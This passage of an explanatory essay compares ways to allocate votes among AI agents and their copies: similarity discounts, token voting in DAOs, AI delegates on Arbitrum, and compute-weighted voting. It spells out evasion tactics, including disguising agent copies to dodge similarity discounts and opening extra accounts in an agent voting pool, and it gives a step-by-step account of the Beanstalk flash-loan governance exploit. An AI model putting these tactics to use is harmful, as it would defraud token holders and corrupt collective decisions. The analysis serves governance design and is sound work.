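where T adds up √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that both supported, and the organiser chooses M. With M = $10, two accounts that give $100 each to one project have T = $100, and their subsidy falls from $200 to about $18. However much they give, it stays below 2M, or $20.

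The limit applies to each pair of accounts, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of accounts. Seven accounts form 21 pairs and can extract almost $420, while 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs and can extract almost $99,000. The discount stops people from gaining by donating more, but they can still gain by opening more accounts. Buterin accepts that such schemes need some kind of identity check. One reader of the proposal suggested using the same discount in elections, so that the more two people's votes had matched in past polls, the less influence the pair would have in the next one.

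Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, found that pairwise discounts failed their definition of collusion resistance. Their own rule, first set out in a 2022 paper, discounts whole groups, such as colleagues or members of one club. Lexicon's *Plural Voting Model* turns it into a voting rule. If nobody belongs to two groups, an option's score is the sum of the square roots of the groups' totals. When the rule compares two groups, it applies an extra square root to members who belong to both or have links to the other group.

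In Lexicon's example, three colleagues each give four votes to option 1 and one vote to option 2, and two strangers each give two votes to option 2. Under quadratic voting, option 1 wins by 6 to 5.83. If the colleagues count as a group, option 1 scores √12 = 3.46 and option 2 scores √3 + √2 + √2 = 4.56, so option 2 wins. Dee's copies, counted as one group, would again have √7 votes, and No would win, as it does under Penrose's rule.

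Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, tried this formula for its subsidies and gave it up. Its groups overlapped so much that nearly every donation got the extra square root, and all projects received similar amounts, whether they were good or bad. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes the replacement. It takes two groups at a time, ignores anyone who belongs to both, and adds to a project's subsidy only if remaining members of each group support the project. From late 2023, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 funding rounds used it, alone or blended with ordinary quadratic funding, and gave out about $4 million. The replacement lacks the mathematical guarantee of the formula Gitcoin dropped, but all eight round managers interviewed for the paper thought it distributed money better than plain quadratic funding.

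### Weights that hold steady when copies arrive

A rule that merged only exact duplicates would be easy to evade, because Dee could change one word in each copy's instructions and get seven votes back. The earlier theory had the same weakness. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows that if a rule treats exact copies strictly as one and is otherwise symmetric, tiny changes in the voters can change their weights sharply.

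Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, avoid the jumps by using every possible cut-off at once. They designed their method for posts in a news feed, but it works for anything with a measurable distance between items, including voters:

1. Choose a cut-off distance and link every two voters who are closer than that.
2. Put voters with exactly the same links (counting each voter as linked to itself) into one class.
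3. Give every class the same weight and divide it equally within the class.
4. Repeat for all cut-offs from zero up to a maximum, α, and average the results.

Suppose α is the distance between two unrelated voters, and Dee's copies differ from each other by a fraction δ of it. At cut-offs below δ, all eleven agents are separate classes and Dee has 7/11 of the weight. At larger cut-offs, the copies form one class out of five. Dee's total share is therefore

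δ × 7/11 + (1 − δ) × 1/5.

If Dee's copies are identical, Dee's share is one fifth, the same as everyone else's, and Yes wins 3–2. If the copies differ by 5 percent, Dee's share is 22 percent, and Yes still wins. Dee and Cai win only if Dee's share exceeds one third, which requires the copies to differ by about 31 percent. Running more copies helps Dee up to a point, but if they differ by less than a sixth, no number of copies is enough to win. Berriaud and colleagues prove more generally that the total weight of a cluster of near-copies has a ceiling that depends on how far apart the copies are, not on how many there are.

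| Rule | Votes for Dee's 7 copies | Votes for 1,000 copies | Result with 7 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per agent | 7 | 1,000 | No, 8–3 |
| Square root of the bloc | 2.65 | 31.6 | No, 3.65–3 |
| Effective number, r = 0.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | Yes, 3–2.52 |
| Equal weight per class, identical copies | 1 | 1 | Yes, 3–2 |

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply a similar discount to the options being voted on rather than to the voters. When people compare AI answers to train a model, answers that closely resemble each other share weight, so near-identical answers do not distort the result.

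### Copies in disguise

All these rules depend on a measure of similarity, which Dee can try to game. Before settling on its current groups, Gitcoin tried and abandoned a scheme that grouped donors who had supported exactly the same set of projects. Anyone with several accounts could defeat it by giving a large sum to one project from every account and a few cents to a different mix of other projects from each. Three other projects allow eight different mixes, enough for all seven of Dee's copies. With 20 projects in a round, more than 500,000 accounts could avoid being grouped together.

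Berriaud and colleagues expect attackers to space their copies just beyond the distance at which the discount applies. They respond that a message becomes less effective as it moves away from the original claim, so a platform can set α to cover every variant that still helps the campaign. That is reasonable for propaganda but doesn't apply to ballots, because an agent with an entirely different personality can still cast the same No vote.

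A better measure would compare the patterns in models' answers. Tieman and Markou took pairs of models and compressed their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, both separately and together. If two texts take up little more space together than one does alone, they share patterns. The researchers subtracted whatever similarity remained after they shuffled the characters, then checked how often the same models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests. The least similar pairs had about half as many shared errors beyond those expected by chance as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers, on their own, barely predicted shared errors.

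Even so, the link (a rank correlation of about −0.2 after allowing for ability and meaning) is too weak to use for deciding how much one agent's vote should count. The models also had no reason to hide their similarities. Dee could tell each copy to write in a different style, and nobody has shown that the measure would still work then.

An attacker can also use a similarity discount to reduce someone else's voting weight. Suppose Dee keeps one agent and disguises the other six as copies of Ada's. Under the rule of equal weight per class, those six and Ada's agent share one vote. Ada's agent casts a seventh of it for Yes, Dee's six cast the rest for No, and No wins by 2.86 to 2.14. The ceiling that Berriaud and colleagues prove allows this, because a cluster may absorb the weight of agents that were already close to it. Their rule guarantees only that Ada's weight never falls to zero.

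### People who agree for good reasons

Good judges agree because they are right. Two independent judges who are each correct 95 percent of the time will give the same answer to about 90 percent of yes-or-no questions. A rule that treats agreement as a sign of copying would penalise them for their accuracy. The effective number of voters avoids this because it uses the correlation of *errors*. Measuring that correlation requires the correct answers, which Kohli and Kim and colleagues had but a DAO voting on next year's budget does not.

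One Gitcoin round manager saw the formula reduce the influence of donors who had independently come to the same conclusion after watching the same projects deliver, round after round. In a simulated news feed, Berriaud and colleagues found that their method gave less weight to an attacker's 20 near-identical posts, but also to six similar posts by unconnected users. They accept this as unavoidable whenever the measure can't distinguish a campaign from real agreement.

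Other designers defend the penalty. A reader of Buterin's proposal worried that it would penalize people who have never met but support every climate project because they all care about the climate. Buterin replied that the discount resets each funding period, so it doesn't build up, and that close-knit groups need less help because they have other ways to cooperate. Climate projects might even gain, since they attract supporters who agree on little else. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen add that natural and planned coordination look the same mathematically. Plurality argues on political grounds that counting allies for less stops the same factions from winning every time and makes people look for partners elsewhere.

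These replies are stronger for subsidies than for votes. When Buterin's formula discounts a pair of donors, the project still receives everything they gave and loses only part of the subsidy. Buterin opposed cutting into the donations themselves. Discounting a voter reduces the vote itself, so no part of it is protected in this way.

Discounting may also improve accuracy very little when every voter is a partial copy of every other. Kohli tried weighting the nine judges by their accuracy and by estimates of their error patterns. The stable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A method that used the correlations directly closed 21 percent on one dataset and did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Dee's seven copies are easy to discount because the other four agents are independent of them. If all eleven agents make similar mistakes,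 reweighting their votes cannot add an independent opinion.

### Pain sensors and decision makers

Another reader of Buterin's proposal expressed the difference between sharing power and pooling information by asking whether voters are "pain sensors" or "decision makers". If climate change hurts a million people, each of them counts, but a million people who repeat one idea about how to respond to it add nothing to what the first person said.

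When the purpose of a vote is to share power, similarity between voters is poor evidence that they deserve less of it. A thousand households on the same river may all want the same dam for the same reason. Their votes are perfectly correlated, but each household still has its own home to lose. Penrose's rule would give them 32 votes in total, and a rule that merges identical voters would give them one.

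Discounting votes by similarity is more appealing when forks have interests of their own. Schwitzgebel's 200 unmerged duplicates would gain voting weight gradually as their lives diverged, without the sudden change that a fixed waiting period brings. But two duplicates who still held the same opinions after twenty years would each have less than a full vote, even though no democracy reduces the votes of human twins who agree.

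If each of Dee's copies had a different model and style, they would still deserve only one vote between them, but a rule that measures how alike agents are would give them more. The same rule could just as easily give separate people too few votes. Suppose Ada, Ben and Eli all use the same popular assistant, while Cai and Dee each run one agent of another kind. The rule would merge the first three votes into one, and No would win 2–1 against the wishes of three of the five people.

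## Votes by stake: the record of token-governed organisations

If each token carries one vote, nobody has to decide which agents are copies. Dee's seven copies, holding 10 tokens between them, have 10 votes, the same as a single agent with 10 tokens. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) have voted this way for years, and much of their activity is recorded on public ledgers, so researchers can check who gains power under this system.

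### How a token vote works

A member usually posts a proposal on a forum, where others discuss it before voting opens. The voting software then uses a snapshot, which records how many tokens each wallet (blockchain account) held at one moment.

Copies gain Dee no extra votes because the snapshot counts each token only in the wallet that held it at the recorded moment. Without the snapshot, one copy could vote with the 10 tokens and send them to the next copy, which could do the same, until Dee had cast 70 votes.

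Holders who don't want to vote can pass their votes to a delegate. They still own their tokens and can change delegates at any time. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) explains that delegates may own few tokens themselves, and that most holders who delegate assign all their votes to one delegate.

To pass, a proposal needs enough support and a quorum, which is a minimum level of participation. On Arbitrum, the quorum for an ordinary decision is 3 percent of the tokens that can be used to vote. If a binding vote succeeds, a program on the blockchain queues the decision and later carries it out, for example by paying a grant. By June 2025, Uniswap had executed 59 of its 87 formal proposals and Compound 317 of 393. Non-binding votes only signal opinion, and a person has to act on them.

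### Who holds the votes

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 DAOs on Ethereum in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. They chose active, public DAOs with the largest treasuries in May 2024 and read token balances from the blockchain as of 1 September 2025. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. The study counts each wallet as one holder, so the true concentration may be higher where one person has several wallets, or lower where an exchange keeps many customers' tokens in one.

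Most tokens are never used to vote. In 36 of the DAOs, holders must register their tokens before they can vote. On average, holders had registered only 21 percent of outstanding tokens, excluding the DAO's own treasury and tokens that staff have yet to earn. Only four of the 36 DAOs had more than half of these tokens registered.

One reason is that people keep tokens on exchanges or lend them out for interest. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending markets held more tokens than members had registered for voting. Exchanges could vote with their customers' tokens, but when Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote on Uniswap in 2022, members protested, and Binance withdrew and called the registration a mistake. Lido, another large DAO, doesn't require registration. According to Pahari and colleagues, Binance holds enough Lido tokens to guarantee the result of any vote there. They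 suggest letting exchanges pass these votes on to their customers.

Almost all the DAOs that require registration let wallets register anonymously. Goldfinch checks voters' identities, and holders have registered 0.43 percent of its tokens. At Nexus Mutual, where people must pass an identity check to own tokens, holders have registered 72 percent. An identity check seems to deter far fewer people when they can't avoid it by not voting.

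The number of voters is also small. *DAO-AI* examined 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. The median proposal had 145 voters, and the winning option typically received 99 percent of the votes cast. Such margins could reflect real agreement, or opponents may have seen no point in voting.

Delegation brings more tokens into the vote but can concentrate power further. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest delegates' share of votes was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin the gap was 19.5 points. Messias and Ide compared delegates' behaviour with the interests that token holders expressed in 14 DAO forums, and found frequent mismatches. The evidence about each holder's interests is thin, since the median user of most of these forums had posted only once or twice. But the main website for choosing a delegate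 lets users sort candidates by voting power, by number of delegations or at random, none of which shows whether a delegate shares the user's views.

A DAO could pay delegates to study proposals, but it is hard to design payments that also make them vote honestly. Beccuti and Schneider prove that if a proposal looks more likely to be good than bad before anyone studies it, or the reverse, no payment rule can give delegates who care only about money a strict reason to vote honestly at every level of effort. Paying only delegates on the winning side, and only if that side is large enough, works better when all delegates put in equal effort, but they might then all vote for whatever they expect to win.

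### Beanstalk and the borrowed majority

The usual case for weighting votes by stake assumes that voters suffer if they make a bad decision. In April 2022, an attacker used votes that carried almost no such risk to take over Beanstalk, the issuer of a digital coin called Bean that was meant to stay at $1. The attacker used flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral.

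gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, reconstructs the attack:

1. On 16 April, the attacker deposited enough Beans to earn the right to make proposals and submitted two. One sent Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, and the other sent $250,000 in Beans to Ukraine's official crypto donation address.
2. The attacker waited one day, the minimum before an emergency vote could take effect.
3. On 17 April, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion from three lending and trading services.
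4. The attacker exchanged the money for tokens that Beanstalk accepted as deposits. Deposits carried votes, and these were enough for a two-thirds majority.
5. The attacker called Beanstalk's emergency function, which checked for a two-thirds majority and executed the proposal at once.
6. The attacker converted the tokens back, repaid the loans and kept the rest.

Steps 3 to 6 took place in one transaction. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million in users' assets. Reports of more than $180 million also include Beans, which the developers later destroyed. By 19 April a Bean was worth about 6.5 cents, according to Fortune (2022), and a developer told users that a bailout was highly unlikely because the project had no venture investors.

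The attacker briefly held the largest stake in Beanstalk and so, on paper, stood to lose the most from its collapse. But the attacker sold that stake before the transaction ended, so the loss fell on everyone who still held Beans, and not on the attacker or the lenders.

The one-day delay didn't help because it ended before the attacker had the votes. Members who checked the count on 16 April would have seen a proposal with little support. The ordinary procedure was safe from this attack because it executed proposals only after voting had closed, and a flash loan can't last from one transaction to the next. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* traces the flaw to measuring votes at execution instead of at an earlier checkpoint. A snapshot from the previous day would have given the attacker's borrowed tokens no votes. Beanstalk gave up on-chain voting soon afterwards and handed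 control to a wallet that several community members ran jointly.

### Locks, delays and what they cost

An early snapshot stops attackers from voting with flash-loaned tokens, but they can still buy tokens before the snapshot and sell them after the vote. Pahari and colleagues describe a buyer who held a large amount of Aave's tokens only long enough to vote on two harmful proposals. They also cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of these, the attacker bought tokens on the open market and used the votes straight away.

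Fifteen of the 48 DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, so that an attacker who harms the DAO still holds tokens that may have lost their value. Some impose a notice period, usually one or two weeks, before holders can withdraw. Others give more votes to people who commit for longer, and those votes shrink as the end of the lock approaches.

None of the DAOs with locks has suffered an attack by someone who bought votes. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and includes only DAOs that were still active, with large treasuries, in 2024, so it excludes any DAO that an attack had ruined before then.

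Locks also reduce participation. In the median DAO that requires them, holders had locked only 27.4 percent of tokens. Where locks are long, many holders use an intermediary that locks their tokens and gives them a tradable substitute. The holders keep most of the income, and the intermediary gets the votes.

| DAO | Longest lock | Intermediary | Intermediary's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer | 1 year | Aura | 65% |
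| Angle | 4 years | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Curve | 4 years | Convex | 53% |
| Frax | 4 years | Convex | 46% |

A four-year lock is meant to give votes to people who will live with the consequences for four years. In these DAOs, the people whose money is at risk leave the voting to someone else and can sell their substitute tokens at any time, though often at a discount.

Delays between the vote and its execution give members time to react. Indexed Finance nearly lost its treasury to a malicious proposal, which members voted down at the last minute after a prominent member raised the alarm. But delays slow every decision, including urgent repairs. On Arbitrum, a proposal takes about five weeks from forum to execution if all goes well, according to Dune. Beanstalk had an emergency function to bypass this kind of delay.

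### AI agents with other people's tokens

Few AI agents vote in DAOs yet. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI with blockchains. Of the 750 with a usable description, only ten were described as having agents that take part in governance, such as Autonolas' Governatooorr, an AI delegate.

*DAO-AI* simulated a voter using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and its results give some idea of how such an agent would vote. The simulated voter's choice matched the outcome 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter. Most of these votes were lopsided, however, and on 156 contested proposals the agent matched the outcome only 54 percent of the time. Its agreement with large majorities is therefore little evidence of how agents would vote when their votes could change the result.

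Event Horizon, a platform that runs AI agents for its users, has tried this in real votes. In September 2024, Arbitrum's members agreed to lend it the votes of 7 million ARB, Arbitrum's token, from their treasury for a year. 404 DAO wrote in *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* that the aim was to give small holders more reason to vote. Users vote on a copy of each proposal, and the whole pool of votes then goes to whichever option wins.

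For six months, only 10 to 15 people took part in a typical Event Horizon vote. Event Horizon then introduced AI agents. A user answers a few questions, which takes less than two minutes, and the agent then reads each proposal and votes until the user tells it to stop. Within two weeks, about 150 agents were voting. Fewer than 150 people may have been following the proposals, because an agent keeps voting after its user loses interest. Event Horizon assumes that users who leave their agents running are satisfied with them.

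The pool also brings back a problem that token voting avoids, which is that people can gain votes by opening more accounts. Event Horizon estimated that each voter controlled about 43,000 ARB, worth some $21,500 at the price it used, so a second account gave its owner that much voting power again. Someone had already voted under several identities shortly before the switch to agents, when turnout was about 30. Event Horizon blamed an identity check that was too easy to pass.

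Event Horizon allows one agent per person or organisation and tries to enforce this by blocking VPNs (services that hide a user's location), tracking internet addresses and comparing the conversations users have with their agents. It can freeze suspicious groups of agents, and their owners can appeal in public. Because these checks identify connections and writing habits rather than people, Event Horizon might mistake colleagues in one office for a single person, or count one person as seven if that person asked an AI to write seven different sets of preferences. The checks also require users to let the company read their chats.

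Event Horizon admits that it can't be certain each agent has a different human behind it, but argues that an attacker's few agents matter less as the pool grows. That is true only if the attacker adds just a few. If 150 genuine agents split 80 to 70, 11 extra agents on the losing side reverse the result and the vote of all 7 million ARB.

Arbitrum had other protections. The group that held the tokens could veto the pool's vote, and Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. Abstaining would keep the pool from doing harm, but it would also leave small holders with no power, because the pool would sit out every vote where it mattered.

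In May 2025, L2BEAT, a research group that votes on Arbitrum, proposed cutting the loan because the pool had brought in few new participants and nobody had approved the change to AI agents. The pool was then Arbitrum's 19th-largest delegate. Members voted to leave it 100,000 ARB, and 6.9 million went back to the treasury, according to the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. The experiment continued on this smaller scale. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025), a ballot on a council election, drew about 385 votes, and the leading candidate received 39.5 percent. If the usual winner-take-all rule applied, that candidate got the pool's entire vote.

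### A second chamber for members

A DAO can keep token voting and add a chamber where each identified member has one vote. If proposals needed approval from both chambers, the proposal in the earlier example that wins 3–2 among people but loses 70–30 by tokens would fail, and so would a proposal that only Cai and Dee wanted. Neither a rich minority nor a poor majority could act alone, but the group would find it harder to change anything.

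Optimism, which governs a family of blockchain networks, built the best-known system with two voting houses. Votes in the Token House are weighted by tokens, while each member of the Citizens' House has one vote. Optimism's *Citizens' House Overview* lists networks, applications and end users as members. These members could veto technical upgrades, approve budgets and elect developers' representatives.

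In July 2025, citizens had one week to veto upgrades after the Token House had voted, according to Optimism's *Special Voting Cycle Roundup#39b*. One member complained that citizens could only react to decisions and deserved a say before the vote. Some later proposals passed unless enough members of the two houses objected. Optimism's voting site shows that 0.47, 1.1 and 3.57 percent voted against three of these, far below the 17 percent needed to block them. The low opposition may mean that members were content or that they weren't paying attention.

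In 2026, Optimism indefinitely suspended its second chamber, the Citizens' House. Its *Governance Update #12* says participation was low and falling. It suggests that members may have had less need for protection, since Optimism now mainly serves businesses that can decide for themselves whether to adopt an upgrade. One member replied that without the Citizens' House, nothing would stop a drift towards rule by the wealthy.

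Optimism's *Season 9* (2026), a broader assessment published that January, argued that spreading work across many separate teams had made the organisation less efficient without making it meaningfully more decentralised. It therefore recommended that voters hold managers to account through vetoes instead of directing the work themselves. Optimism's foundation had an interest in this conclusion, since it later planned to ask members to put it in charge of the treasury.

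Optimism's experiment is also a weak test of whether a second chamber can restrain large holders. In *Petition*, getty.gfxlabs.eth pointed out that neither house could execute code and that both relied on the foundation even to create proposals. The experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to keep members voting, and a chamber in which few members vote is also easier to capture.

### Do those with the most to lose decide?

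The main argument for allocating votes by stake is that large holders lose most when a DAO makes a bad decision, so they have the strongest reason to vote carefully. Small holders have little reason to spend hours studying a proposal, because their votes rarely change the result. DAOs that lock voters' tokens have not been attacked with bought votes, which supports this argument, at least where voters can't sell quickly.

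Elsewhere, the people who vote are often not the ones who bear the loss. Beanstalk's attacker voted with borrowed money, Convex votes with its customers' tokens, and Event Horizon's users voted with Arbitrum's treasury. Some people with a lot to lose have no votes, such as those who held Beans without depositing them in Beanstalk.

Large holders can also profit at other members' expense. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research in which managers of DAO proposals earned 9.5 percent more than the market through insider trading, while other voters made no significant short-term gains. It also cites a study of 872 DAOs in which, on average, founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes to control 7.5 percent of the DAOs by themselves. These insiders may care a great deal about their project's future, but they can also sell their tokens before others learn what they know.

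The usual objection to counting stake is that it gives wealthier holders more power, and the figures for the ten largest holders support this objection. In *DAO-AI*'s contested votes, the agent agreed with 67 percent of voters on average, but those voters had only 45 percent of the votes cast. Large holders therefore often disagreed with most voters.

Another objection is that an agent with no assets has no vote. This is appropriate for Dee's copies, since they have no interests apart from Dee's. Schwitzgebel's 200 duplicates, who went on to live separate lives, would have a stronger objection. Copying a mind does not copy its money, so a duplicate that started with nothing could not vote until it could afford tokens, however much the DAO's decisions affected it. A DAO could lend or give tokens to such agents, as Arbitrum did for small holders, but it would then have to prevent anyone from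 collecting a second share by making another copy.

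## Votes by compute: proof of work and the speed of minds

An agent needs a computer to run, but it doesn't need to own any tokens. If votes were allocated by computing power, every running agent would have some to count, and an owner would gain nothing by starting more copies on the same machines. Bitcoin has used a rule of this kind since 2009.

### One CPU, one vote

Bitcoin's users have to agree on the order of payments, because someone could send the same coin to two people, and only the first payment should count. Banks solve this by keeping the records themselves. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, wanted to do without a bank. Users could have voted on the order, with one vote per internet address, but anyone able to obtain many addresses would have won. Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System*, proposed counting computation instead and called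 the result "one-CPU-one-vote" (a CPU is a computer's main processor). It works like this:

1. Miners collect new payments into a block, which also contains the hash of the previous block.
2. Each miner puts one number after another into its block until the block's hash begins with enough zeros.
3. The first to succeed sends the block to everyone else to check.
4. Miners accept the block by building the next one on top of it.
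5. If two chains of blocks compete, miners follow the one that took more work.

Miners find blocks in proportion to their computing power, so the chain that most of the computing power supports usually grows fastest, without anyone counting ballots. But a minority can sometimes get ahead by luck. An attacker might pay a shop, then secretly build another chain without that payment and publish it once it is longer than the public one. Nakamoto calculated how many blocks the shop should wait for to keep the attacker's chance of success below 0.1 percent.

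| Attacker's share of computing power | Blocks to wait for | Time at ten minutes per block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | about 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | more than 2 days |

An attacker with half the computing power or more always catches up eventually. Smaller shares can still be dangerous. The developer b10c (2025) notes in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* that a miner with 40 percent has about an even chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks.

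### What the votes decide

Even an attacker with a majority of the computing power can't create coins from nothing or spend other people's money, because everyone else's software rejects blocks that break the rules. But the attacker can take back recent payments or keep other people's payents out of the ledger. Compute votes therefore determine which valid version of the ledger is used, but not what makes a version valid.

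In August 2026, Bitcoin's users split over that. Supporters of a proposal called BIP-110 wanted temporary limits on the data people store in Bitcoin transactions. From block 961,632, their software rejected every block whose miner had not signalled support. Nearly all miners carried on without signalling. *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (b10c, 2026) records that each side found its own block 961,632 on 8 August. Three days later, the minority had found only two blocks and the majority's chain was more than 400 blocks ahead.

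The developer Luke Dashjr, who sided with the minority, estimates that it had about 0.15 percent of the earlier computing power. Bitcoin makes mining easier when blocks come too slowly, but only after every 2,016 blocks, and the minority would have needed about 25 years to mine that many. In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr calls the majority's blocks invalid and describes how the minority switched to a different hash function. Existing mining machines can't compute it, so the miners who had outvoted the minority could no longer use them to vote on its chain.

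AI agents that voted by compute would face the same problem. They would first have to agree on which computations count, and they couldn't settle that by counting computations.

### Rigs and pools

Few people can now mine with an ordinary computer. Miners use specialised machines called rigs and large amounts of electricity, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026). An ordinary CPU still has a vote in principle, but a rig computes so many more hashes that the CPU's vote is worth almost nothing. Bitmain, the dominant maker of mining chips, also owns the second-largest mining pool, AntPool, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*.

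Miners who want a steady income join pools, which divide rewards among their members. In most pools, the operator chooses which payments go into each block, so miners who join give up their votes. Foundry runs the largest pool but does no mining itself, so all of its voting power comes from other companies' machines.

In early October 2026, Foundry's pool had 26.6 percent of Bitcoin's computing power, AntPool 21.0, F2Pool 16.4, ViaBTC 9.8 and SpiderPool 7.0, according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. The three largest together had 64 percent. In May 2017, when mining was at its least concentrated since pools became common, the six largest pools together had a similar share.

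These figures may understate the concentration. b10c reports that several smaller pools sent their miners block templates very similar to AntPool's, and were probably passing on its work under their own names. If these pools are counted as part of AntPool, six pools mined more than 95 percent of blocks in April 2025. Operating under several names doesn't give AntPool more votes, but it makes it harder for others to see how many votes AntPool controls.

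Miners can leave a pool whose operator misuses its power, which limits the misuse. Some pools, such as Ocean, let miners choose the payments themselves. Ocean's share grew from less than 1 percent in April 2025 to 2.9 percent in October 2026, so most miners still leave the choice to someone else.

### Ten years in one

If Dee's seven agents use 14 units of compute, Dee could instead run one agent seven times as fast on the same hardware, and would have 14 votes either way. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an em (a human mind emulated in software) is roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson expects this to hold from at least a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

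The estimate is about hardware, not votes, but it supports an argument that compute is a fair thing to count. Suppose a mind that runs at s times human speed costs ks a year, where k is the cost at human speed. A group of minds with speeds s₁, …, sₙ then costs

k(s₁ + … + sₙ)

a year, and in that year its members together live through s₁ + … + sₙ years of experience. One vote per unit of compute is therefore the same rule as one vote per year of experience. An em at ten times human speed lives under each law for ten times as long as its human neighbours do, so it has more at stake in most laws. If power should follow stakes, it should have more votes.

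Giving everyone one vote also disadvantages fast minds because they see fewer elections in the same amount of subjective time. If elections are held every four years and there is no minimum voting age, a mind that lives for 80 years at human speed can vote 20 times. A mind that experiences 80 years at ten times human speed exists for eight calendar years and can vote twice. With ten votes in each election, it would cast 20 over its life, the same as the slower mind.

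Not everything at stake grows with speed, however. A mind that runs at a millionth of human speed experiences about 32 seconds a year and would have practically no vote, but it would still lose the rest of its life if the others voted to delete it. The rule would also let the hardware's owner take away a mind's votes by slowing it down.

Ems could also buy speed. Hanson notes that they could change speed by changing hardware, so a rich em could speed up just before an election. To limit this, the electoral office could count each em's average speed over the previous four years. Running ten times faster for a single day would then add only about 0.6 percent to an em's votes, but an em that could afford the higher speed for all four years would still have ten times as many votes.

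In a vote that pools information, experience is a weaker reason to give a mind extra weight. A mind that has thought about a question for ten years may answer it better than one that has thought about it for a year, but it still contributes one opinion. Giving it ten votes would have the same effect as giving one vote each to ten copies that always agree.

The argument also depends on every em needing about the same compute for each moment of experience. That is plausible for emulated human brains, which share a common design, but AI models vary widely in size and structure. Even if some of them had experiences, a model that used ten times as much compute as another to write the same sentence would not necessarily have had ten times as much experience.

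### Who would have the votes

*Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If chip owners received votes in proportion to their compute, these five companies could together outvote everyone else, even under a two-thirds requirement. Three mining pools have a smaller share of Bitcoin's computing power, and they only manage machines that other people own.

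Owners rent out much of this compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. Votes would be distributed quite differently if they went to the chips' users instead of their owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it.

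Even the user could be any of several parties. When Ada's agent answers a question, a cloud company may own the chip, an AI developer may rent it, Ada may pay for the answer, and the agent itself runs on the chip. If all five people in the example rented from one cloud company and votes went to the chips' owner, that company would have all 40 votes. If votes went to whoever paid for the agent's work, the count would be 24–16 for Yes, as before. The count would be the same if votes went to the agents themselves, but the cloud company could change it by switching off Eli's agent.

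Dee's copies only carry out instructions, so it seems right to give the vote to the person who pays. Schwitzgebel's 200 independent duplicates would need votes of their own, along with some right to keep running. Otherwise, whoever owned their hardware would control how many votes they had.

### Measuring compute

A group could meter the compute that agents use in their normal work, but this penalises efficiency. Suppose Eli switches to a model that does the same job with 4 units of compute instead of 20. Yes now loses 16–8, although nobody has changed their mind. To keep the votes, Eli would have to waste 16 units, and anyone else who wanted more votes could waste compute too.

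Bitcoin avoids this by giving every miner the same puzzle, so a more efficient machine wins more votes for the same electricity. But the computation has no other use. The puzzle can also reward shortcuts instead of computation. Dashjr points to ASICBoost, a technique that lets specialised hardware skip a substantial part of the calculation.

Counting the hardware that people own would waste less electricity, but it would give votes to idle machines. It would also require an exchange rate between chips. Epoch AI converts each type into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which is good enough for a rough estimate of who owns what. But a small change to the conversion could decide an election, and chip makers would have a reason to lobby for a favourable rate.

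Checking the numbers is difficult in either case. A cloud company could report how much compute each agent used, but voters would have to trust the company and let it see which agents were theirs. A puzzle doesn't require trust, but it shows only how much computing power is behind an account, so Dee could connect a warehouse of machines that had never run an agent.

No known body of AI agents allocates votes by compute. The closest working example may be Gonka, a network of computer owners, called hosts, who rent out their machines to run AI models. Co-creator Anastasia Matveeva (2026) writes in *A Decentralized Network for High Efficiency AI Compute* that "governance follows compute." Hosts vote on software upgrades, network settings and which models to add. According to Gonka's *Voting on Proposals*, the network recalculates each host's votes at regular intervals from tests of computing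 power, and hosts check one another's results. A host that fails has no votes in the next period.

In Gonka, a host's computing power determines how many votes it can have, but the host gets only 20 percent of them automatically and must lock up the network's coins to get the rest. According to Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation*, new hosts have no votes in their first period, and three "guardians" run by the project team get about 25 percent of all votes until the network is larger.

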